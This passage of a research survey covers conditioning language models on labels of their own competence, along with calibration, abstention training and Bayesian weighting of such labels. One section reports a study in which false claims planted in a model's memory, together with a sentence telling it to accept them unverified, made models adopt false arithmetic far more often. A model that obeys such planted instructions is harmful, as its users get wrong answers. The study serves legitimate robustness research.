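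These results are consistent with the chemistry experiment. Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so they could not have seen a model abandon a right one. Aneesh and colleagues counted a wrong answer as repaired only if the new answer was right, so their 6% doesn't measure how often the model swapped one wrong answer for another. In both experiments, the model often failed to find the right answer after being told that its answer was wrong. More information helped. On AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict. A competence label is more like the bare verdict because it contains no hint about the answer, so it is likely to be more useful for deciding whether to answer than for finding a better answer.

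### The same claim from a different source

Where a claim appears in the prompt can matter as much as its content. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also added an exact copy of the false statement, presented as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

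The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one kind of outside copy significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the statement. The largest increase in each of these ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of cases when a copy appeared in memory.

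Repetition alone doesn't explain this. In a control test with Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy of the statement inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. The same model rejected the statement in 17% of cases with no copy, 40% with a copy between meaningless tags, and 70% with a copy labelled as system memory. These figures count how often a model named the error, but the models often recalculated without mentioning it and got the right answer. The changes in final accuracy were not significant.

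Chen, Su and colleagues also tried to mislead models on problems the models had already solved. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false arithmetic claim in about 83% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from outside. This supports the reading that models treat outside claims as evidence, since the model evidently checked them before using them. But adding a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%. So the same claim in the same place could work as evidence or as an order, depending on the surrounding text. If competence labels behave similarly, a prompt that calls the label an estimate may get a very different response from one that tells the model to rely on it.

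There is reason to expect models to resist false labels about their competence less than they resist false arithmetic. A model can recalculate 5 × 16, but it has no comparable way to check whether it knows which city was European City of Culture in 1990. It can produce an answer, but the label is supposed to correct the confidence that comes with having one. In Kim and Moon's experiment with swapped records, every open model moved towards a false account of its own performance, which fits this expectation.

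### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many prompts begin by giving the model a persona, such as "You are an expert in math". This is also a claim about competence, but it is the same for every question and nobody has measured whether it is true. The persona can't add knowledge, so any effect on accuracy must come from how the model uses what it already knows.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Giving a model an expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

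*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. A "safety monitor" persona, however, increased refusals of harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Both effects were larger in models that developers had trained more heavily to follow system prompts. This favours the instruction reading, because there is no obvious reason for such training to make a persona better evidence about what a model knows. One possible explanation, suggested by Hu and colleagues, is that the persona puts the model into a mode of following instructions that interferes with recalling facts.

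The two teams used different models, questions and personas, which may be why one found mostly neutral effects and the other a loss. Other work also finds little benefit for accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects in earlier tests as small and hard to predict. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions under 38 expert roles and found only small overall differences, although the personas made answers seem more expert and less clear. A KNOWN label could similarly make the quiz assistant sound more authoritative about "York" without making it more likely to be right.

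Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried claims of low competence. They told models that they were uneducated or had a primary school, middle school, high school, college or graduate education. Each step up raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order most often, in 51–88% of tasks, depending on the model. A line in the prompt can't remove what a model learned in training, so the models were most likely playing the role they were given.

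Treating a competence label as a role to play would be a bad response. A quiz assistant that did this with UNKNOWN might answer as an ignorant person would, when the developers wanted it to say "I don't know". Stating an education level had a small average effect, and these prompts never offered the option to abstain. Fine-tuning can explicitly teach a model the intended response, but it can also teach the model to follow labels that are plainly wrong.

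## How is a model trained to act on these labels, and what was gained?

Two systems come closest to training a model on competence labels. Mielke and colleagues built a chatbot that restates its answer in a more or less confident tone, depending on how likely the answer is to be right. In UAlign, Xue and colleagues put two estimates of what a model knows into its prompt and trained it by reinforcement learning. Both papers report gains, but the chatbot's tokens controlled only its tone, and we can't tell from UAlign's tests how much its model relies on the estimates.

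### A chatbot that learns to sound unsure

Mielke and colleagues started with BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that Facebook had built for casual conversation. It answered only about 5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, yet nearly 30% of its replies sounded confident. The researchers wanted to change the tone of the replies without changing the answers.

Their predictor, which they call a calibrator, uses BlenderBot's internal states for the question and its own answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on 50,000 questions with BlenderBot's answers, which a program graded by searching each reply for the correct answer.

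A second model, which also started out as BlenderBot, writes the reply that the user sees. Mielke and colleagues fine-tuned it in two stages:

1. A classifier judged how confident BlenderBot's own answers to 25,000 questions sounded, and the researchers turned each verdict into a control token for admitting ignorance, expressing doubt or sounding sure. They threw out the wrong and off-topic answers and trained the model to produce the remaining ones from the question and the token.
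2. The researchers then added BlenderBot's original answer to the input, along with another token that read "same" or "different". The target was the reply that the stage 1 model gave to that question with that tone. "Same" meant that both answers were right, and "different" that only one was. They dropped pairs in which both were wrong.

The second stage was necessary because the stage 1 model often changed the answer along with the tone. When the researchers told it to sound sure, it kept only 56.81% of BlenderBot's correct answers correct. After stage 2, with the original answer in view and the extra token set to "same", it kept 88.46%, so changing the tone still made about one correct answer in nine wrong. The model controlled tone reliably. Human annotators agreed that 96% of the replies with the "sure" token sounded sure, and that about 99% of the replies with the other two tokens did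 not.

The researchers connected the calibrator to the chatbot with thresholds that turn the calibrator's probability into a token. They searched for the thresholds that made confident replies right most often on 1,000 questions, and found 0 and 0.375. The chatbot sounds sure when the probability is above 0.375 and expresses doubt when it is lower. Because the other threshold is 0, the chatbot never receives the token for admitting ignorance.

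On the other 3,793 questions, the share of confident replies that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while overall accuracy did not change significantly (4.8% to 5.1%). The chatbot reached the higher share by sounding sure far less often, in 72 replies instead of 1,062. About 28 of the 72 were right, compared with about 145 of the 1,062, so it now hedged most of its correct answers too. That is reasonable for a model that is wrong 95% of the time. Some of the gain did not depend on the predictor, since forcing the doubtful token on every question raised the share to 22.2%.

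Mielke and colleagues also tried calibrators with less information and concluded that the question alone was almost enough. All versions had an ECE below 0.02, but a constant prediction of 5% would do about as well, so log loss is more informative here. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened, and lower is better. The full calibrator scored 0.165, the version without the answer 0.180, and BERT, a small separate language model that sees only the text, 0.164. A constant prediction of 4.8% would score about 0.193 (with natural logarithms), so the version without the answer achieved a little under half of the full calibrator's improvement. Since BERT did about as well as the full calibrator, the chatbot's internal states seem to have added nothing that BERT couldn't get from the text.

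This experiment is only indirect evidence about competence labels. The second model was trained on tokens that described how an answer sounded, and the calibrator's predictions were used only after training. The model therefore had no chance to learn that the doubtful token goes with wrong answers (the researchers had even removed the wrong answers from stage 1). It learned to follow an instruction about tone, and a threshold outside the model determined which tone to use.

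Newer models can do this kind of rewriting without special training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers to each question, picked the most common one and tried several ways of estimating confidence in it. Agreement among the samples worked best. They corrected the estimate with a curve fitted on 30% of the questions, then looked up five phrases that express roughly that much confidence and asked an ordinary model, GPT-OSS-20B, to work them into the answer. When they used agreement to estimate confidence, the gap between how sure the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 45–59%, depending on the question set. Other language models, rather than people, judged how sure each answer sounded.

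Yeh and colleagues also gave the rewriting model the estimate as a probability distribution, without the phrases. The model's wording then followed the estimate much less closely. An untrained model may therefore follow a label in words more closely than a numerical one.

### Two estimates in the prompt

UAlign begins with the confidence score c and the semantic entropy e, both calculated from ten sampled answers to each training question. The questions came from TriviaQA, from science exams (SciQ) and from Google searches (NQ-Open). The researchers then trained four models, all based on either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B:

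- Two predictors read only the question. One estimates c and the other e.
- A reward model reads the question, one of the sampled answers and both measured numbers, and judges whether the answer is correct.
- The policy, which is the conditioned model, reads the question and the two predicted numbers and writes the reply.

The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model tries out replies and gradually makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. The reward for a reply y to question x is

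r = θ(x, y, c, e) − β · KL[π(x, c, e) ‖ π₀(x)]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original model π₀. KL measures how much the policy's probabilities for possible replies differ from the original model's, and β scales the penalty.

The City of Culture question (c = 0.2, e = 1.22) counts as known under UAlign's rule, so the ideal reply is "Glasgow", not a refusal. Xue and colleagues especially want to draw out such half-known facts. They argue that entropy helps find them, because when confidence is low but the wrong answers are scattered, no single wrong answer is a strong rival to the right one.

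They evaluated the system with two measures:

precision = (known questions answered correctly) / (known questions)

truthfulness = (known questions answered correctly + unknown questions refused) / (all questions)

Refusing to answer a known question lowers "precision" here, just as a wrong answer does, whereas the term usually means the share of given answers that are right. A lucky correct answer to an unknown question counts towards neither measure.

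The most important comparisons are with RL-PPO and R-Tuning. RL-PPO is the same reinforcement learning without the two estimates. R-Tuning is ordinary fine-tuning, also without a label, in which the target reply is the correct answer for known questions and "Sorry, I don't know" for unknown ones. The table gives averages over the three question sets, in per cent.

| | Llama-3-8B: precision | Llama-3-8B: truthfulness | Mistral-7B: precision | Mistral-7B: truthfulness |
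|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two examples, no training | 65.6 | 40.3 | 66.2 | 38.4 |
| R-Tuning | 64.0 | 39.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| RL-PPO | 68.7 | 41.7 | 68.1 | 39.5 |
| UAlign | 70.7 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 41.8 |
| UAlign without entropy | 70.2 | 44.3 | 68.4 | 40.6 |
| UAlign without confidence | 67.5 | 41.0 | 65.5 | 38.8 |

A few of the averages printed in the paper don't match its own results for the three sets, so the table uses averages calculated from those results. With these averages, UAlign leads RL-PPO in precision by 2.0 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral, instead of 2.7 for both. It leads in truthfulness by 2.0 points for Llama and 2.3 for Mistral. So the labels helped both models a little, and most of UAlign's larger lead over R-Tuning comes from the change to reinforcement learning.

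Nearly all of the benefit came from the confidence score. With entropy alone, both models did worse than with no label. Dropping entropy and keeping confidence raised Llama's truthfulness from 43.7% to 44.3%, with the largest gain on the Google searches (26.1% to 27.6%), and lowered its precision by only half a point. On Mistral, dropping entropy lowered both truthfulness and precision by more than a point. The differences are so small, with no margins of error, that it is hard to tell whether entropy is worth including.

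### Did UAlign learn to refuse?

The two measures allow a rough check. The model prompted with two ordinary examples presumably almost never refused, so its truthfulness divided by its precision gives the share of questions that count as known. For Llama on the science questions, this is 44.3/70.4, or about 63%. UAlign answered 76.4% of the known questions correctly, which is 48.1% of all questions, and its truthfulness was 48.0%. That leaves no room for justified refusals. On the Google searches, the same calculation suggests that UAlign refused about 6% of the unknown questions. (For trivia, the published figures don't fit together, as the right answers alone would exceed the truthfulness, so these estimates are only approximate.)

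If this is right, UAlign's gain came almost entirely from better answers to known questions. That may be unsurprising, because the reward model learned from sampled answers, and Xue and colleagues don't explain how it came to reward refusals. A quiz assistant trained this way would get somewhat more questions right but still rarely say "I don't know".

It is also unclear how a number such as 0.2 helps a model find the right answer, since it doesn't indicate which city is correct. The estimates may have helped mainly by improving the reward model during training. On the science questions with Llama, the reward model's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 86.4% when it could read both numbers. But a reward model that reads c = 0.9 can become more accurate by approving nearly every answer to that question, which doesn't help the policy choose between two possible answers. To test whether the estimates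 helped mainly through the reward model, one could give them to the reward model alone and train a policy that never sees them. If that policy did just as well, the label in the prompt would be unnecessary.

### Measured and predicted labels in training

Since measured labels are almost never wrong, it matters which kind of label each part of the two systems learned from.

| Model | What it read in training | What it read afterwards |
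|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's rewriting model | Tokens for how sure an answer sounded | Tokens chosen from the calibrator's predictions |
| UAlign's reward model | Measured confidence and entropy | Predicted values, while it trained the policy |
| UAlign's policy | Predicted confidence and entropy | Predicted confidence and entropy |

UAlign thus trained its policy with the kind of label the policy would later receive. Some of those labels must have been misleading, because the confidence predictor's AUROC on trivia was only 0.80 for Llama and 0.82 for Mistral. This match between training and use is a strength of the design, and other developers could copy it with little effort.

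The reward model is a weaker point because it was trained with measured confidence scores but received predicted ones during reinforcement learning. Each measured score came from the same ten answers that the reward model was learning to judge. A score of 0 therefore always meant that all ten were wrong, and the reward model could learn to rely on it completely. If the predictor then wrongly gave a question a 0, the reward model might have given a correct answer a low reward.

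The policy's labels were probably also more accurate in training than in use. The predictors learned from the same questions that the policy then trained on, and predictors are usually more accurate on questions they have seen. The developers could avoid this by training the predictors on half of the questions and using them to label the other half.

Labels about a model's knowledge can also go out of date, because training changes the model. Xue and colleagues checked for this by measuring Llama's confidence scores on 9,960 trivia questions before and after training. The number of questions with a score of at least 0.75 rose from 4,261 to 4,469. The shift was small, so the old predictors remained usable. They also added little time. Answering the trivia test set took 66 minutes with them and 58 minutes with the original model.

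UAlign's appendices cover costs, measures, baselines and the accuracy of the predictors, but no experiment swaps the policy's labels for false ones. The policy might therefore depend heavily on its labels or largely ignore them.

### Doubt about an earlier answer or a single claim

More recent systems let a model answer first and then show it an estimate of how good the answer is. *SGIC* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that come with ten passages, most of them irrelevant. After the model's first attempt, the system turns the probabilities of the answer's tokens into a doubt score from 0 to 100. It adds the answer and this score to the prompt, along with a score for each passage showing how unsure the model is when it answers from that passage alone. The model then answers the question again.

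To create training examples, the researchers repeated this until the model answered correctly or reached a limit on the number of rounds. They discarded questions the model still answered incorrectly and fine-tuned it on the final prompts, with the correct answers as targets. The scores can be calculated without an answer key, so the model receives the same kind of label in training and in use. This system fits the definition of a conditioned model better than the other trained systems described here, although it can't abstain and its scores come from the model's own probabilities rather than a trained predictor.

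On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, Llama2-7B-Chat gave exactly the right answer in 69.1% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning. Showing the model its earlier answers raised this to 71.8%, adding doubt scores for those answers raised it to 76.2%, and adding the passage scores raised it to 77.2%. But whenever scores were available, the system also used them outside the model to choose the final answer from several rounds. Some of the 4.4 points gained by adding the doubt scores may therefore come from this selection rather than from the model's use of the scores.

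Chen, Yao and colleagues also tested perfect scores, which were low for correct answers and relevant passages and high for everything else. Accuracy rose to 85.7%, so better predictors could help considerably. But part of that rise must come from telling the model which passages to read, and a label on a question the model answers from memory gives no such hint. The passages may also explain why flagging doubt helped more here than in the chemistry experiment, where the model had nothing new to consult and corrected few of its wrong answers.

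Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the idea to single claims in long answers. One probe finds factual claims as Gemma-3-12B writes them, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt has the model maintain, retract or correct it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to respond well to these prompts. The reward came from two more probes, which imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts at about a ninetieth of the cost.

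The full system was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, 13 from retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate. The original model, with the same alarms and its own corrections inserted in the same way, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so it could make fairly good use of the alarms without training. Training added more, although the 58% also includes the benefit of picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

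The alarm is a predicted label about the model's own knowledge, both in training and in use. Unlike UAlign's numbers, it comes with an explicit choice that includes keeping the claim. But the model receives alarms only for claims that the probe marks as doubtful, so it isn't trained on the equivalent of a KNOWN label.

### Showing a model its own answers

Belief-augmented generation, a method from Baan and colleagues, puts ten of the model's own sampled answers into the prompt and uses no training or labels. They instruct the model to answer if the samples largely agree, to abstain if the samples contradict each other on the facts, and to ask the user for clarification if the samples seem to reflect different interpretations of the question.

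The researchers tested this on 1,832 real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous, with another model playing the user. To separate the effect of the samples from the effect of permission to abstain or ask, they also ran the same instructions without samples. Qwen3-14B was right 40.1% of the time by default, 42.8% with the instructions alone, and 58.8–63.8% with the samples, depending on the prompt's wording. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 59.1%, 67.4% and 68.4–69.8%, so most of its gain came from the instructions.

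These accuracies leave out the questions on which a model abstained, and abstention accounts for most of Qwen's improvement. After seeing the samples, Qwen3-14B mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. By default, it would have been right on 68.5% of the questions it then answered directly and on only 12.2% of those where it abstained, so about one abstention in eight withheld a right answer. With the instructions alone, the two figures were much closer, at 45.2% and 19.6%.

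The models were worse at telling their own ignorance from ambiguity in the question. When the samples named different actors for the same role, a model would sometimes invent several versions of the film and ask which one the user meant. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each question requires ten full answers before the model can begin its reply.

None of these results test a competence label directly. A list of conflicting answers gives the model more information than the word UNKNOWN, because it shows what the model is unsure about. But the results do show that models can make reasonable decisions from evidence about their own uncertainty without fine-tuning, so a trained system should have to beat both a well-written prompt and an unlabeled model.

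### Training the hedge into the model

If developers can estimate what a model knows, they can also use the estimates only to write the training examples, and leave the label out of the input. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version faithful uncertainty tuning. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
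2. For each answer, the researchers calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. They convert that share into one of nine expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and another model works the expression into the answer.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the questions and the hedged answers.

In the running example, five of the ten answers were "York", so each of them matches four of the other nine, a share of 0.44. Each "Glasgow" matches only one other answer, a share of 0.11. The training examples therefore describe York as possible and Glasgow as "almost impossible". The model thus learns to report how strongly it leans towards an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

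Eikema and colleagues scored how well a model's expressed certainty matched the agreement among its samples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. On questions about obscure facts, OLMo2-13B scored 0.52, rising to 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on the obscure facts and by 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points on the other sets. Creating the data took 15 hours and the training about two and a half hours on a single processor.

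The trained model described about a third of its answers to the obscure questions as "impossible", where a person would say "I don't know". Its hedges depend on agreement among samples, as semantic entropy does, so it still expresses confidence in any mistake it makes consistently.

Other developers have varied what the model learns to say. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), the model is trained to say "I'm not sure." if the original model gave the tokens of its answer a low average log-probability, and to give that original answer otherwise. This was competitive with choosing the questions with an answer key, as R-Tuning does. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes training on hedged sentences at five levels of confidence, written by stronger models such as GPT-5. A model can also learn to give a number, as in *From Entropy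 to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), or to add a "sure" or "unsure" marker after its answer, as in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025). All of these models state their own uncertainty and receive no label when in use.

A model trained this way needs no predictor once it is in use, so false labels can't mislead it at that stage. But it also learns any errors in the estimates, and developers have to retrain it to use a better predictor or get more cautious replies. If the label is in the input instead, they can replace the predictor or change the threshold without retraining the model, provided that it responds sensibly to the new labels.

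There is little direct evidence on which approach works better. UAlign beat R-Tuning, which trains refusals into the model, by 6.7 points of precision on Llama and 10.3 on Mistral. But UAlign also used reinforcement learning, while R-Tuning used ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without any label accounted for 4.7 of those points on Llama and 8.6 on Mistral.

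## How much weight should a model give the label?

A model with a label in its input has two sources of information about whether it will be right: its own evidence and the label. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine them. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the label = odds from the model's own evidence × P(label | right) / P(label | wrong)

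The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the predictor gives this label to questions the model would get right with how often it does so for questions the model would get wrong.

Suppose the quiz assistant's chance of being right is 0.3 based on its own evidence, which is odds of 3/7, and the label is KNOWN. The predictor gives KNOWN to 90% of the questions the assistant gets right and to 10% of those it gets wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds rise to 27/7, a probability of about 0.79. If the predictor is right only 70% of the time in both groups, the ratio is 7/3 and the odds rise to 1, a probability of 0.5.

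The table gives the ideal estimate for other starting points.

| Chance of being right, from the model's own evidence | KNOWN, 70% reliable | KNOWN, 90% reliable | UNKNOWN, 70% reliable | UNKNOWN, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

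Even a fairly reliable label shouldn't always override a model's own confidence. If a model's confidence in its answer is 0.95 before it sees the label, an UNKNOWN label that is 90% reliable should lower that confidence to about two-thirds.

These figures assume that the predictor is equally reliable in both groups, which real predictors rarely are. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a predictor that labels every question KNOWN is also right 80% of the time, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so the model should give the labels no weight. Developers therefore need to measure the predictor's reliability in each group separately.

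### When answering pays

Whether 0.79 is high enough depends on the price of a mistake. As with the scoring rule in the first section, answering pays only above a threshold. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and an abstention scores zero, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), as He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. For a penalty of 2, the threshold is 2/3, and answering earns 3p − 2 points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold t in the instructions of ordinary tests, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. (One of its examples pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

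*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the reject option with a fixed penalty to a rule Chow published in 1970. The paper points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. A model can therefore give a label somewhat too much weight and still make the right choice.

In the example, though, the error matters. Suppose the assistant learned to multiply its odds by 9 because its training labels were 90% reliable, but the labels in use are only 70% reliable. It still estimates a 0.79 chance of being right and answers, although its real chance is 0.5. On average it loses 0.5 points on each such question, whereas it would lose nothing by abstaining. An assistant makes the opposite mistake if it learned from 70% reliable labels and later receives 90% reliable ones. It abstains when its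 real chance of being right is 0.79, and gives up an average of about 0.38 points each time.

A good estimate helps only if the model acts on the threshold, and Moon's untrained models barely did. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow many thresholds also failed, and He and colleagues found two reasons. The training method, GRPO, samples several replies to a question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When a group of replies contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 2. The original penalty also grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, which makes training unstable once the division is removed.

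He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the highest threshold required. The model received no competence label, so the experiment supports only the second half of the calculation, from estimate to decision.

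### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio is correct only if the label's errors are independent of the model's own evidence. Among the questions the model gets wrong, a false KNOWN must be equally likely whether the model's own evidence looks good or bad. The same must hold for a false UNKNOWN among the questions it gets right. A probe that reads the model's activations will usually violate this condition, because the model's own confidence comes from the same activations.

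In the extreme case, the label only repeats evidence the assistant has already used, so the correct multiplier for its odds is 1. Suppose the assistant gets half of its questions right, and its only evidence about which ones is an internal signal that is right 60% of the time. When the signal is favourable, the chance of a correct answer is 0.6, so with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, the assistant should abstain. A probe then reads the same signal and outputs KNOWN. An accurate test of the probe finds it 60% reliable, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the assistant multiplies its odds of 1.5 by this ratio, it gets 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and answers. Its real chance of being correct is still 0.6, so it loses 0.2 points on average.

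*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies, but worse than two independent reports. Most predictors probably resemble the two newspapers. They share some of the model's evidence and add some of their own. The likelihood ratio must then take the model's evidence E into account:

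P(label | right, E) / P(label | wrong, E)

Developers can estimate this by sorting checked questions by the model's own confidence and measuring the predictor's two rates within each group.

A percentage label can also lead the assistant to count the base rate twice. Suppose the assistant gets 30% of questions right and has no specific information about this one, so its own estimate is 0.3. A calibrated predictor that also lacks specific information will output 30% too. Multiplying the odds of the two estimates gives odds of 9/49, or a probability of 0.16, even though neither estimate contains information specific to this question. Dividing the label's odds by the base-rate odds first avoids this error. In this case it gives a multiplier of 1, which leaves the estimate at 0.3.

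It is unclear how much a probe's label overlaps with information the model already uses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models decide whether to abstain by comparing an internal confidence signal with a threshold. Strengthening that signal in Gemma 3 27B made the model abstain less, and weakening it made the model abstain more. The probabilities of the answer options and the confidence the model stated in words each helped predict abstention, but neither fully captured the richer internal state. A probe on that state could therefore pick up information that both measures miss, but some of that information may already influence the model's choice, in which case the label would repeat it.

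### Can models do this weighing?

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested a similar problem in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each of two sources sent three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and one if they are copies.

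With a little reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both matched the exact weights at the intermediate levels almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning, gave three copies the weight of 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to its starting estimate.

Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the first report from each source, but this did not reliably help. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. It also harmed Opus and Sol when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. Telling a conditioned model to disregard its label whenever it already has an opinion could backfire similarly. A more promising approach is to state how reliable the label is and how much it overlaps with the model's own confidence.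 However, the models in this experiment did not have to judge their own knowledge, and a model's confidence is not given as a number in the prompt.

Models tend to give their own initial estimates too little weight when they combine them with outside evidence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured the probabilities a model assigned to various answers to arithmetic problems, then showed it one of those answers as a suggestion from a user or a tool. An ideal model would add the new evidence to its full original log-odds, giving them a weight of 1. The nine models gave their original log-odds weights of only 0.20 to 0.65. Every model gave them less weight when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user.

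If the quiz assistant treated labels this way and gave its own odds a weight of 0.4, those odds would change from 3/7 to (3/7)^0.4, or about 0.71. A 90% reliable KNOWN label would then raise its estimate to 0.87 instead of 0.79, and a 70% reliable one would raise it to 0.62 instead of 0.5. This extrapolates from suggested answers to labels, which don't propose an answer.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models most readily accepted the mistakes they were already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of cases and comparable wrong answers in 6%. The equivalent problem for competence labels would be a predictor whose false KNOWN labels fall on the questions where the model is already too confident, which the predictor's average reliability wouldn't reveal.

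### Why training teaches reliance

Fine-tuning doesn't ask a model to apply Bayes' rule. It rewards whatever lowers the loss, and a label lowers the loss only as far as it adds information that the question lacks. Write X for the question, L for the label and Y for the target reply. The measure of this added information is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; L | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, L)

where H is the average uncertainty that remains about the target. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, prove that a model that ignores the extra input cannot bring its average loss below H(Y | X). A model that reads it can reach H(Y | X, L), and reading it is the only way to close the gap. Their proof concerns descriptions of upcoming text, but the mathematics is the same for any label.

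Consider a group of questions that look equally hard to the assistant. For half of them the target is an answer, and for the other half it is "I don't know". Without a label, the choice between the two kinds of reply carries one bit of uncertainty. A measured label that determined the targets removes the whole bit. A label that is right 90% of the time removes 0.53 bits, and one that is right 70% of the time removes only 0.12. So the incentive to read the label shrinks much faster than its reliability. At perfect reliability the likelihood ratio is infinite, and the model has no reason to let its own evidence count for anything. (Jia and Wu found that models followed their answer markers far more when the markers had been more reliable in training.)

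Measured labels can also reveal information about the correct answer. A measured confidence score of 0.2 on the City of Culture question means that the right answer came up twice in ten tries, which leaves only Glasgow and Liverpool. Even the cruder label UNKNOWN, if it is used for fewer than five right answers, rules out York, which came up five times. If the assistant's probabilities match how often it sampled each answer, the score raises its probability for Glasgow from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts the loss on that answer from 2.3 bits to 1.

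Training on such scores with correct answers as targets therefore rewards the model for using the score as a clue. For a new question, a predicted score of 0.2 doesn't contain that clue, because the predictor hasn't seen the answer. A model that had learned to treat 0.2 as a sign that another of its answers was right would abandon its first choice without good reason. UAlign avoided this problem by training its policy on predicted values. But predicted labels can also leak answers if the predictor has memorised the questions it labels.

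A label that a predictor computes from the question alone adds no information beyond the question (its conditional mutual information is zero), since anyone who fully understood the question could work out the label. Castillo and colleagues make this point about their Mancelle models, which are given descriptions of the real upcoming text in training but must predict those descriptions when the models are used. The same is true of a probe's label, because the activations the probe takes as input are computed from the question.

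The theorem is compatible with the first calculation, in which a good label multiplied the odds by 9. That calculation applied Bayes' rule to the model's own evidence, which is only what the model manages to extract from the question, while the theorem concerns everything the question reveals to an ideal reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives a formal account of this gap. A message in code contains all the information of the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns a great deal when someone else decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that a feature computed from the input creates no information but can make existing information easier to use.

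A predicted label can help a real model, and fine-tuning can teach the model to use it. The benefit should shrink as the model gets better at judging its own knowledge. A measured label stays useful in training however good the model becomes, as long as the question doesn't make the answer certain.

### Is the label simply easier to learn?

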